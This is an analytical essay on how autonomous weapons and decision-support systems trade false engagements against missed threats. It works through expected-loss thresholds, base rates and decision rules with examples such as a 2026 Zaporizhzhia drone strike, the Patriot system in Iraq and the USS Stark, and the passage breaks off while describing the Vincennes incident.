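# Firing or holding fire: how autonomous weapons weigh the benefits, burdens and risks of acting and not acting

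## The choice between firing and holding fire

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When its sensors detect something, it either fires or holds fire, and either choice can lead to the wrong people dying, such as an ambulance crew it fires on or people hit by a missile it lets pass. Soldiers have always had to weigh such risks. With autonomous weapons, software does part of the weighing, using settings that people chose before the target was detected.

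On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya attack drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, according to the Ukrainian news site Цензор.НЕТ in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. The regional governor at first counted two dead and nine wounded, one of them an eight-year-old boy, according to the Ukrainian outlet Главком in *Російський дрон вдарив по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. The final toll was three dead: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

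Seven weeks later *The New York Times* published an investigation of the strike, which the independent Russian outlet Meduza summarised in *NYT* (2026). According to the investigation, the operators chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. Once there, the drone's software reportedly chose what to hit, perhaps propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Ukraine has documented from such a weapon. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe Russia had not previously killed anyone without a "human in the loop", a person who approves the final attack.

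Most of the evidence comes from the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city, which Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined. They found video cameras but no antenna that an operator could have used to steer them. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the Zaporizhzhia strike was not encrypted, so the experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone would attack.

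The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone in its last seconds. It is much weaker evidence that software selected the target, because a drone can also follow stored terrain images to a fixed point, as some cruise missiles have long done. The main evidence for software selection is the code, which the public knows only through experts from one side of the war. The *Times* reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Earlier finds lend some support, though these reports also come from Ukrainian forces. Ukraine had recovered a similar drone without an antenna before 6 July, and sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) dates the first interceptions of such Molniyas to late June. It is therefore fairly safe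 to say that no person guided the drone at the end. The software probably picked its own aim point, but the evidence for that is thinner.

### Weapons that select and software that advises

If the software did pick the aim point, the Molniya fits the most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026) find in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many other states and organisations use essentially the same wording. The American version also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can select and engage targets without further input. It does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies on some readings, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military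 Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

Many drones that the press calls "AI drones" fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still selects the target. An operator picks a vehicle on the video feed, and machine vision steers the drone to it over the last stretch of flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. According to Meduza, this was until now the only large-scale use of machine vision in attack drones.

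A decision-support system is software that identifies or recommends targets but leaves the order to attack to a person. It may filter and flag information, forecast enemy troop movements, or propose an action. According to Blanchard and Bruun, a misidentification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, while the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. How much protection that gives depends on the person. People tend to accept what a machine proposes (psychologists call this automation bias), and an officer who approves every recommendation provides little check on errors. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in practice.

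Both kinds of system start from a *contact*, which is anything a sensor has detected that has not yet been identified. To *engage* is to use force against the contact, and to *hold fire* is to refrain. The system can also wait while its sensors collect more evidence, or refer the decision to a person. Waiting uses time and fuel, and referral needs a working link to someone who can answer. The Molniya's builders ruled out referral by leaving out the antenna, presumably because a weapon that needs no radio signal keeps working when the defender jams the frequencies.

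### Four outcomes

Once a contact's true identity is known, every decision about it falls into one of four categories. The table uses invented numbers for a night on which an air-defence system detects 100 contacts, 20 of them attack drones and 80 harmless.

| | System engages | System holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact is a genuine threat or lawful target** | Correct engagement: 18 | Missed threat: 2 |
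| **Contact is neither** | False engagement: 4 | Correct restraint: 76 |

A *false engagement* is an attack on a person or object wrongly taken for a lawful target or a threat. A *missed threat* is a genuine threat or lawful target that the system did not engage. On this night, the system stopped 90 per cent of the attack drones and spared 95 per cent of the harmless contacts, but four of its 22 shots, more than one in six, were fired at something harmless. These figures are all accurate, but they give quite different pictures of the night. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the first two and leave out the third, which an airline would want to know.

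The two kinds of error also trade off against each other. Suppose the engineers raise the firing threshold, the probability that a contact is hostile above which the system engages. False engagements might fall from four to one, and missed threats might rise from two to six. With the same sensors and software, changing the threshold cannot reduce both numbers. Whether the change is worth making depends on how bad each error is, which the table does not show.

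Waiting and referral have no column of their own because they only postpone the choice. If an attack drone reaches its target while the system is still observing it, or while an officer is still looking at the screen, the result is a missed threat. The person or program deciding has sensor data and perhaps a probability, but which row applies becomes known only afterwards, if at all. Even a sensible decision can therefore end in a false engagement, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was sensible or reckless.

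The table leaves out a large class of deaths, those from *incidental civilian harm*, which is harm to civilians from an attack on a correctly identified target. If an interceptor hits a real attack drone above a housing estate and the debris kills a family, the table records a correct engagement because the identification was right. In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed a definition that covers weapons capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood criticise this definition, arguing that even a system built only to destroy objects can meet it when wreckage falls on inhabited areas.

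False engagement and incidental harm need different remedies. Better target recognition reduces false engagements, but it doesn't protect bystanders, such as a family under falling debris. Their safety depends on an estimate of who is nearby and what the weapon will do to them, so a system with perfect recognition could still kill many civilians.

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are hard to classify. If the petrol station was a lawful military target, the three people who died there suffered incidental harm, and the legal question is whether that harm was excessive. If it was an ordinary civilian business, the strike was an attack on a civilian object. In that case the software may have recognised what its developers had trained it to recognise, and the error or the crime lay with the people who chose the station and drew up the target list. The wall adds another difficulty, because a drone that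 hits a building on its way has failed at flying, whatever its recognition software did. Testing how well the software distinguishes a propane tank from a water tank would not have revealed any of these problems.

### Benefits, burdens and risks

The four boxes record whether a decision was right, but not what harm or loss it caused. To assess that, it helps to separate benefits, burdens and risks. A *benefit* is a good that an option brings or may bring. A *burden* is a harm or loss that it is certain to bring. A *risk* is a harm that it may bring, described by its probability and size.

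Suppose an air-defence system is guarding a power station at night and a slow aircraft approaches. If the system fires, the possible benefit is that it destroys an attack drone and the night shift survives. The burden is one interceptor, which is used up whatever the aircraft turns out to be. The risk is perhaps one chance in fifty that the aircraft is a medical helicopter and the system kills the four people aboard. If the system holds fire, the benefit is that it still has the interceptor when the next aircraft arrives. The burden is that the night shift remains exposed and has to stop work and shelter for as long as the aircraft is overhead. The risk is that the aircraft is an attack drone and hits the turbine hall.

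Burdens are easy to forget because they come with correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Firing uses up an interceptor even when it is the right choice, and correctly holding fire still leaves people exposed until the contact has gone. These burdens are small compared with a human life when there is only one contact, but they add up when attacks come in waves, as Ukrainian investigators say the Molniya launches at Zaporizhzhia did. Over a night of such attacks, a defender can identify every contact correctly and still run out of interceptors before morning.

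An analyst comparing the two options can also count the same lives twice. If firing would save the ten people on the night shift, the analyst can count those lives as a benefit of firing or as a loss under holding fire. Counting them as both makes the difference between the options look like twenty lives instead of ten. The four people in the helicopter can also be counted twice, if their deaths are listed as a risk of firing and their survival as a benefit of holding fire. The analyst can avoid this error by fully describing what happens under each option and counting each person once under each.

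### Who does the weighing, and when

By the time an autonomous weapon detects a target, people have already settled most of the choice between firing and holding fire, at two earlier levels. Those outside the field often picture the machine making this choice alone at the moment of detection.

Designers make the first decisions, months or years before the weapon is used. They decide what the sensors can see, what examples the recognition software learns from and how much evidence the weapon needs before it fires. They write the target profile, the general description of what the weapon is to attack. They also decide whether the weapon can refer a case to a person or break off an attack. Designers can weigh only types of situation, for example by asking how often a fuel truck looks like a school bus from above, because they can't know who will be on a particular bus.

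The commander then chooses the place, the time, the number of weapons and how long they stay active. The commander may know things that the weapon's sensors cannot register, for instance that refugees use a certain road on Fridays. But as the weapon's user, the commander "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" (ICRC, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*). The surroundings and generalised target profiles determine the strikes (ICRC 2026). A commander who sends out such a weapon therefore approves a range of possible attacks, some much worse than others, without knowing which will happen.

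At the third level, the machine applies the designer's settings, within the commander's limits, to whatever its sensors detect. Its information is more recent than the designer's or the commander's but usually narrower, because it can use only what its sensors record and its programming covers.

Blanchard and Bruun draw a similar picture from military doctrine. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, drawing up targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can shape several. However, the decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

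In Zaporizhzhia, the developers trained the software on certain kinds of object, and the operators sent it to a petrol station in a city. The software had a live camera image of the place. Neither Meduza nor Цензор.НЕТ describes any rule that would have called off the attack because people were standing there. If no such rule existed, neither a person nor the software weighed those three lives at the only point when they were visible. This is one reason to agree with Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use.

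It would be a mistake, though, to blame these deaths on autonomy alone. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a large city can expect to hit some customers. A human pilot under the same orders might have killed the same people, or might have seen them and turned away, and nobody can tell from the wreckage which would have happened.

### Which systems make the last choice today

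Lundgren and Wood list missile interception systems among the weapons that have met the standard definition of an autonomous weapon for decades, along with landmines and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar emissions. The main argument for letting an interceptor system fire by itself is that an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to react.

Loitering munitions, a newer group, are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Ukrainian military intelligence describes one Russian model, the V2U, as a loitering munition with artificial intelligence. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, has reported another, the Geran Seeker, with automatic target recognition and guidance. He judges that autonomous target selection is in the first stages of combat testing in both armies, according to the Romanian broadcaster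 Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

The most recent autonomous weapon is the cheap one-way drone that selects targets on board. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine has also tested its own in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that the Ukrainian systems had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and had killed no civilians, according to Цензор.НЕТ, but this is a warring party's account of its own weapon. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cautions that the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, as the Greek site Newsbeast reports in *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. People still choose the area and launch the drone.

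A single definition covers all these weapons, and Lundgren and Wood consider it too broad for most purposes. It includes weapons whose sensors are likely to find different things, which matters for the choice between firing and holding fire. An interceptor system set to engage only objects that move like ballistic missiles will encounter few harmless objects, while a drone searching a city street for targets will be surrounded by them.

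## Expected loss and the probability needed to fire

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way to compare firing with holding fire when the contact's identity is in doubt. It uses *expected loss*, the sum of an option's possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 5. Choosing the option with the smaller expected loss gives a formula for the firing threshold.

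### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, so that 1 − p is the probability that it is harmless. Let L(false) be the loss from a false engagement and L(missed) the loss from a missed threat, both in the same unit. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Firing then causes a loss only if the contact is harmless, and holding fire only if it is hostile:

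- expected loss of firing = (1 − p) × L(false)
- expected loss of holding fire = p × L(missed)

Firing is better when the first is smaller than the second. Collecting the terms in p on one side gives L(false) < p × (L(false) + L(missed)), so the system should fire only if

**p > L(false) / (L(false) + L(missed))**

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. It depends only on the *loss ratio*, which is how many times worse a false engagement is counted than a missed threat, so the unit of loss doesn't matter. With a loss ratio of k, the threshold is k/(k + 1).

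| Loss ratio | Firing threshold |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.990 |

Raising the probability required to fire from 0.952 to 0.990 cuts the tolerated chance of error from one in 21 to one in 101. The derivation also applies to decisions that don't involve weapons. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for choices such as whether a college should intervene when a student may drop out. Schmitt and Schauss, two scholars of the law of war, have proposed a related inequality for legal doubt.

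The ratio can also fall below one. *Active Classification* (2011), on robots that inspect objects under water, notes that missing an explosive could be far worse than a false alarm. The power station from the previous section is a similar case if only deaths count, because a false engagement puts four lives at risk and a missed threat puts ten. The threshold is then 4/14, or 0.286. With one chance in fifty that the aircraft is the medical helicopter, firing has an expected loss of 0.08 deaths and holding fire 9.8. But firing also has the lower expected loss when the aircraft is as likely to be the helicopter as a weapon. Anyone who objects to firing then probably thinks that killing four people is worse than failing to save four, and the formula can include this view only through a higher loss ratio.

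Correct decisions can also carry losses, and the loss ratio can include them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, model an autonomous weapon and give each of the four outcomes its own value. The numerator of the ratio is then the loss from firing minus the loss from holding fire when the contact is harmless. The denominator is the loss from holding fire minus the loss from firing when the contact is hostile. Suppose a false engagement has a loss of 20 and a missed threat a loss of 1, but destroying a real target is expected to cause incidental civilian harm with a loss of 0.5. Firing at a real target now gains only half as much, so the ratio doubles to 40 and the threshold rises to 0.976. If the loss from incidental harm reaches 1, firing gains nothing even when the target is real, so no degree of certainty justifies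 it.

In their numerical example, Douer and Meyer set this ratio to two-thirds, which gives a threshold of 0.4. The weapon in the example would therefore attack some contacts that were more likely harmless than hostile. A designer who used the same ratio in a real weapon would be making a drastic moral choice. Douer and Meyer chose it to study how responsibility divides between operator and machine, and they report that their conclusions hold for other values.

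### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Tests of a sensor do not give p directly. They show what share of real targets the sensor recognises (its hit rate, h) and what share of harmless objects it mistakes for targets (its false-alarm rate, f). The probability that a particular alarm is right also depends on the *base rate*, b, which is the share of genuine threats among all contacts before anyone considers the sensor's evidence. Bayes' rule combines the three:

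**p = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)**

The numerator is the share of all contacts that are real targets and set off the alarm. The denominator is the share of all contacts that set off the alarm for any reason. The rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds that a contact is hostile after an alarm equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by h/f, the *likelihood ratio*.

*Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical loitering drone that hunts for enemy armoured vehicles. In testing it recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles, but it also mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for them. Trumbull gives no loss ratio or base rate, so the values that follow are assumptions. If hitting a bus is 20 times as bad as letting an armoured vehicle go, the firing threshold is 0.952.

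Suppose the area contains 100 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses. The drone raises 109 alarms, 99 for armoured vehicles and 10 for buses, so p is 99/109, or 0.908. That is below the threshold, so the drone should hold fire. Attacking on every alarm would hit 10 buses at a loss of 20 each, or 200 in total, while ignoring every alarm would let 99 armoured vehicles go at a loss of 1 each, or 99 in total. The table shows how the answer changes with the number of buses.

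| Buses per 100 armoured vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | p after an alarm | Decision at a loss ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 0.497 | Hold fire |
| 100 | 99 | 10 | 0.908 | Hold fire |
| 50 | 99 | 5 | 0.9519 | Hold fire, just |
| 20 | 99 | 2 | 0.980 | Fire |

The sensor is the same in every row. An alarm multiplies the odds by 9.9, and a threshold of 0.952 requires odds of 20 to 1, so firing makes sense only if there are slightly more than two armoured vehicles for every bus. Many people would set the loss ratio for a bus full of children well above 20. At a ratio of 100, there would have to be about ten armoured vehicles for every bus.

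Trumbull accepts that the one-in-ten error looks legally problematic at first, but argues that commanders can reduce the danger by limiting when and where the drone flies. His two main measures are flying at night and staying at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked at night. Flying at night lowers L(false), because a school bus is then probably empty, but doesn't change the false-alarm rate. Staying away from schools raises the base rate, because the drone meets fewer buses. If flying at night cut the loss ratio to 2, the threshold would fall to 0.667. The drone could then fire where vehicles and buses were equally common, but not where buses outnumbered vehicles ten to one, unless staying away from schools removed most of the buses. However, buses still driving at night in a war zone may be evacuating people, in which case an average over all buses would understate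 the loss from hitting one of them.

The Patriot air-defence system faced a much more extreme base rate in Iraq in 2003. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The batteries also fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. That is an error rate of about 0.005 per cent of flights, far below the drone's 10 per cent, but only nine of the eleven engagements, or about 82 per cent, were correct. The loss ratio of 20 may not suit this case, since commanders feared chemical warheads and a missed missile could have killed many people. Firing on every such alarm would have passed the test at any loss ratio below 4.5.

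The overall figure also does not show differences between types of alarm. Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and Iraq put almost no aircraft in the air. In *Patriot Plane Postmortem* (2003), the former Pentagon testing director Philip Coyle says that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British". The base rate for that type of alarm was close to zero, so p was probably very low even if the radar match looked good. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot as a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust its software. It was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

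### Trading one error for the other

Trumbull's two percentages describe the drone at one setting. Most recognition software gives each contact a score, and the designers choose the cut-off above which a score counts as an alarm. With a higher cut-off, the drone mistakes fewer buses for targets but misses more armoured vehicles. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. A sensor no better than chance produces a straight diagonal line, and a better one produces a curve that bends towards the top left corner, where it would catch every target and raise no false alarms. Changing the cut-off moves the weapon along its curve, but raising the curve requires a better sensor or better software.

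*Signal detection theory*, which treats a sensor's output as a mixture of signal and noise, describes such curves with one number. Douer and Meyer assume that the scores of targets and of harmless objects form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′ ("d-prime"). A sensor with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two groups apart. Their formulas give a d′ of about 3.6 for a drone with 99 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms, and this value can be used to calculate the same drone's hit and false-alarm rates at other settings. The losses in the table are for 100 armoured vehicles and count each missed vehicle as 1 and each bus hit as 20.

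| Buses mistaken | Armoured vehicles recognised | Loss with 100 buses | Loss with 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 201 | 2,001 |
| 5% | 97.5% | 103 | 1,003 |
| 1% | 90% | 30 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 32 | 50 |
| 0% (never fires) | 0% | 100 | 100 |

At its original setting, the drone does more harm than one that never fires, but at a stricter setting it does much less. With 100 buses and the best cut-off, it mistakes about 0.4 per cent of the buses for armoured vehicles and recognises 83 per cent of the armoured vehicles, which reduces the loss to 25. The earlier conclusion that the drone should hold fire therefore applies to an alarm that reports only yes or no. If the software reports the score, the drone can act on strong matches and ignore weak ones.

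The best cut-off also depends on the base rate. It is the score at which the likelihood ratio equals the loss ratio multiplied by the number of harmless contacts per target. If buses and armoured vehicles are equally common, the drone should fire only at contacts whose score is at least 20 times as common among armoured vehicles as among buses. If there are ten buses per armoured vehicle, the score must be at least 200 times as common. A commander who moves the drone from a front line to a town should therefore change its cut-off.

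The stricter rows may be less reliable because they depend on the bell curves keeping their shape far from the peak, where test data are scarce. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone misidentifies fewer than one bus in a thousand, testers would have to show it nearly 3,000 representative buses without an error.

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a trade-off of this kind in a program that searched Pakistani phone data for al-Qaeda couriers. According to the agency's slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the software scored about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers). If analysts accepted missing half of the couriers, the software could keep its false-alarm rate down to 0.18 per cent, or 0.008 per cent with more training data. The miss rate is based on just seven known courier selectors. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize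 A Terrorist?* explains that the agency trained the software on six of them and had it look for the seventh.

The first rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms among 55 million selectors, and the improved one about 4,400. If there were 100 couriers to find (an invented number), the improved software would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, and p would be about 0.01. For p to reach 0.952, the data would have to include about 176,000 couriers. One of the high scorers highlighted in the slides probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Someone who covers militants may well travel as their couriers do. The slides do not show that a high score ever led to a strike. Such software may be quite useful for choosing whom to investigate further, but its error rate would have been far too high for choosing whom to kill.

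### Rules that do without probabilities

In all these examples the base rate was either invented or counted afterwards. A commander may not know within a factor of ten how many buses are on the roads. Some decision rules need no probability that the contact is hostile. Others reject the idea of trading errors against each other at a fixed rate. For an alarm from the drone, they start from this table of losses:

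| | Contact is an armoured vehicle | Contact is a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | 0 | 20 |
| **Hold fire** | 1 | 0 |

*Maximin*, short for maximising the minimum payoff, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from game theory by treating nature as an opponent who always does the most damaging thing. The worst result of firing is a loss of 20 and the worst result of holding fire is a loss of 1, so the drone holds fire. It would hold fire at any loss ratio above one and on any evidence, even over a column of a thousand tanks with one bus behind it, so following the rule in this form has the same effect as not having the weapon.

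Maximin is more useful when engineers apply it to the cut-off instead of the single shot. They know the sensor's error rates but not how many contacts will be buses, so they choose the cut-off with the smallest expected loss per contact in the worse of two cases, a bus or an armoured vehicle. Under the bell-curve assumptions, that cut-off mistakes about 0.65 per cent of buses for armoured vehicles and misses about 13 per cent of armoured vehicles. The expected loss is 0.13 in both cases, so it stays the same whatever the base rate. However, a drone set this way ignores what the commander knows about the area.

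*Minimax regret*, proposed by Leonard Savage, compares each result with the best that was possible in the circumstances. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describe the method as subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column, then choosing the row whose largest regret is smallest. For the drone, the regrets equal the losses because each column already contains a zero. The largest regret is 20 for firing and 1 for holding fire, so the drone again holds fire.

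The two rules disagree when some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that if the contact is an armoured vehicle, it has already called in artillery that will cause a loss of 25 whatever the drone does. The loss from firing is then 25 if the contact is a vehicle and 20 if it is a bus. The loss from holding fire is 26 if it is a vehicle and 0 if it is a bus. Maximin now recommends firing, because 25 is less than 26, and so it risks hitting a bus to reduce a largely unavoidable loss by one unit. The maximum regret is still 20 for firing and 1 for holding fire, so minimax regret still recommends holding fire. The firing threshold doesn't change either, since the artillery adds the same 25 to both options. This is a serious problem with using maximin for weapons, because soldiers often face losses that they can no longer prevent.

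The TU Delft slides recommend the regret rule for elected politicians who may have to justify a decision afterwards. Many military commanders are in the same position, though a decision that is easy to defend at an inquiry can still be wrong. Observing the battlefield cannot settle which rule is best. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by the axioms, or general principles of choice, that each satisfies.

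The last alternative is a fixed limit on false engagements. An authority decides what share of harmless contacts the weapon may attack, and engineers then design it to detect as many real targets as possible within that limit. This follows the approach to statistical testing in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933). Among all tests with the same limit, the one based on the likelihood ratio has the most power, meaning it detects the most targets (*Neyman-Pearson lemma*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

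If the drone may attack at most 1 per cent of buses, the version Trumbull describes fails. A version with an adjustable cut-off can meet the limit by raising it, and still recognises 90 per cent of armoured vehicles. A version that can only report yes or no could meet the limit by attacking a random tenth of the objects it flags, but it would then attack only 9.9 per cent of armoured vehicles.

A ceiling is simple to write into a contract or regulation, and testers can check it without knowing the base rate. But it limits only the risk to each bus, so the number of buses hit rises with the number present. Among 1,000 buses and 100 armoured vehicles, the compliant drone hits ten buses and 90 armoured vehicles. Among 100,000 buses and the same 100 armoured vehicles, it hits 1,000 buses and still 90 armoured vehicles.

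The ceiling also implies a loss ratio, even if the regulator refuses to state one. At the cut-off that produces 1 per cent false alarms, the weakest score on which the drone fires is about 6.6 times as common among armoured vehicles as among buses. With equal numbers of each, firing on that score makes sense only if hitting a bus is at most 6.6 times as bad as missing an armoured vehicle. With ten buses per armoured vehicle, the figure drops to 0.66. The regulator would then be treating hitting a bus as less bad than missing an armoured vehicle, presumably without meaning to. A ceiling therefore works best with a limit on where the weapon may operate.

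### Who sets the losses, and what they count

The formula turns a loss ratio into a threshold, but people have to choose the ratio. In a civilian setting, *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) varies the loss from a robot's error from half to 20 times the loss from handing the decision over. The best policy lets the robot act on every prediction when the ratio is low, but hands over many of them when it is 20. The practitioner has to set both losses.

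For a weapon, the practitioner could be the designer, the operator or the armed force that buys it. Douer and Meyer point out that these may disagree. In their model, a rational operator relies less on a machine whose designers valued the outcomes differently, even when the machine's sensor is better than the operator's eyes. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share in determining what gets attacked is under 10 per cent if both use similar criteria, but 40 to 50 per cent if their criteria differ more than tenfold. A disagreement about values can cancel much of the benefit of a good sensor. An autonomous weapon avoids this problem only because the operator no longer has a say over individual targets.

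*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous system could derive such weights itself. The system would simulate many scenarios that vary in proportionality and in how well its own forces are protected, calculate the weights and then decide whether to fire. Simulation can estimate how many soldiers and civilians each choice endangers, but it probably can't establish how many missed tanks are as bad as hitting one bus of children unless someone has already built an answer into the scoring.

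The same proposal shows how a performance figure can contain a value judgement. In its invented use case, a sensor identifies armoured vehicles with 85 per cent precision, which means that 85 per cent of the contacts it labels as targets are targets. If the weapon fired on that label alone, its designers would be accepting that a false engagement is at most 5.7 times as bad as a missed threat. The use case adds a separate check for civilians, which should raise the probability above 85 per cent. Still, anyone who approves a weapon can divide the share of correct alarms by the share of false ones and ask whether a false engagement is really no worse than that many missed threats.

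Language models may fail to apply the ratio even when people supply one. Yamin and colleagues tested six models small enough to run on local hardware, using 200 cases from fields such as finance and medicine. They first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone, then added the loss from each kind of error and had the model choose between acting and holding. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. The probabilities also shifted once the losses were added, although the evidence had not changed. This shift means the losses are counted twice, once in the threshold and again in p.

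The researchers then replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence in half the cases. Without both costs, no threshold can be calculated, so the correct answer is to make no decision. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11 to 43 per cent of all cases. Training raised this to at least 85 per cent. None of the cases were military, and earlier studies found larger models fairly coherent. But a decision-support system built on a small model could recommend a strike even when no one had specified how much harm a mistake would do.

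Even someone setting the losses honestly has to decide what to include in them. L(false) for a bus depends on whether it carries 40 children or nobody, and a drone that cannot tell has to use an average. Adding up losses treats hitting ten buses as exactly ten times as bad as hitting one, which a government might dispute if it fears losing public support after the second. L(missed) is often even harder to estimate, because an armoured vehicle that the drone lets go may sit in a barn for a week, kill a platoon that afternoon, or be destroyed by another weapon an hour later. Since the threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses, an error in L(missed) matters as much as an equal proportional error in L(false).

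## What holding fire costs, and who bears it

The harm done by holding fire depends on the baseline, the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a rocket kills five people after a defensive battery holds fire. If the battery stops four out of five rockets it fires at, holding fire led to four more deaths, on average, than firing would have. Compared with having no battery, it led to no extra deaths, because the rocket would have killed the same five people. The first comparison is the right one for deciding whether to fire, while the second helps to judge whether installing the battery has left anyone worse off.

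### Stark and Vincennes

The US Navy made both kinds of error in the Persian Gulf, in two incidents less than 14 months apart. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships.

On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter approached the American frigate USS Stark. According to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released with many redactions, the ship's radar picked up the fighter at 20:58. At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send it a standard radio warning, and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons answered, "No, wait". The fighter turned towards the ship at 21:05, but nobody noticed until the officer saw the turn at 21:07, about when the pilot launched his first missile. Two missiles hit the ship at 21:09, killing 37 sailors, and the crew never fired a weapon.

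The crew had heard in a briefing that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The US Naval Institute's *Stark Report* explains why they were still relaxed. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. Iraq was practically an ally, and mistakenly shooting down one of its aircraft would have been a serious embarrassment.

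A rough calculation suggests that the crew were right not to fire on first sight. Counting only lives, shooting down a harmless aircraft would have killed one pilot, while failing to stop the attack killed 37 sailors, so firing was justified if the chance of an attack exceeded 1 in 38, or 2.6 per cent. With no attack on an American warship in 330 missions, the chance of one on the next mission was probably below 0.9 per cent. At that upper limit, evidence three times as common among attackers as among passing aircraft would have justified firing, and the turn towards the ship may have been evidence that strong. If the true chance was one in a thousand, the evidence would have had to be 27 times as common. The calculation leaves out political harm and assumes that a shot would have stopped the attack.

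The Stark's crew also had much less drastic options than shooting down the fighter. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. Her crew radioed for identification at 39 miles, turned the ship so that her weapons could fire at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, which confuses incoming missiles. The pilot never turned towards her. The Stark also carried Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots at approaching missiles, but her crew had left it on standby. Using it against a missile in flight would have been unlikely to kill anyone by mistake.

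Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system, properly used, could have defended her before the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The US Naval Institute is less sure that her sensors gave timely warning of the missiles. Either way, the crew held fire by default, and it is hard to find a moment when anyone aboard weighed that against firing.

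On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons-control system.

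| | What the captain heard | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
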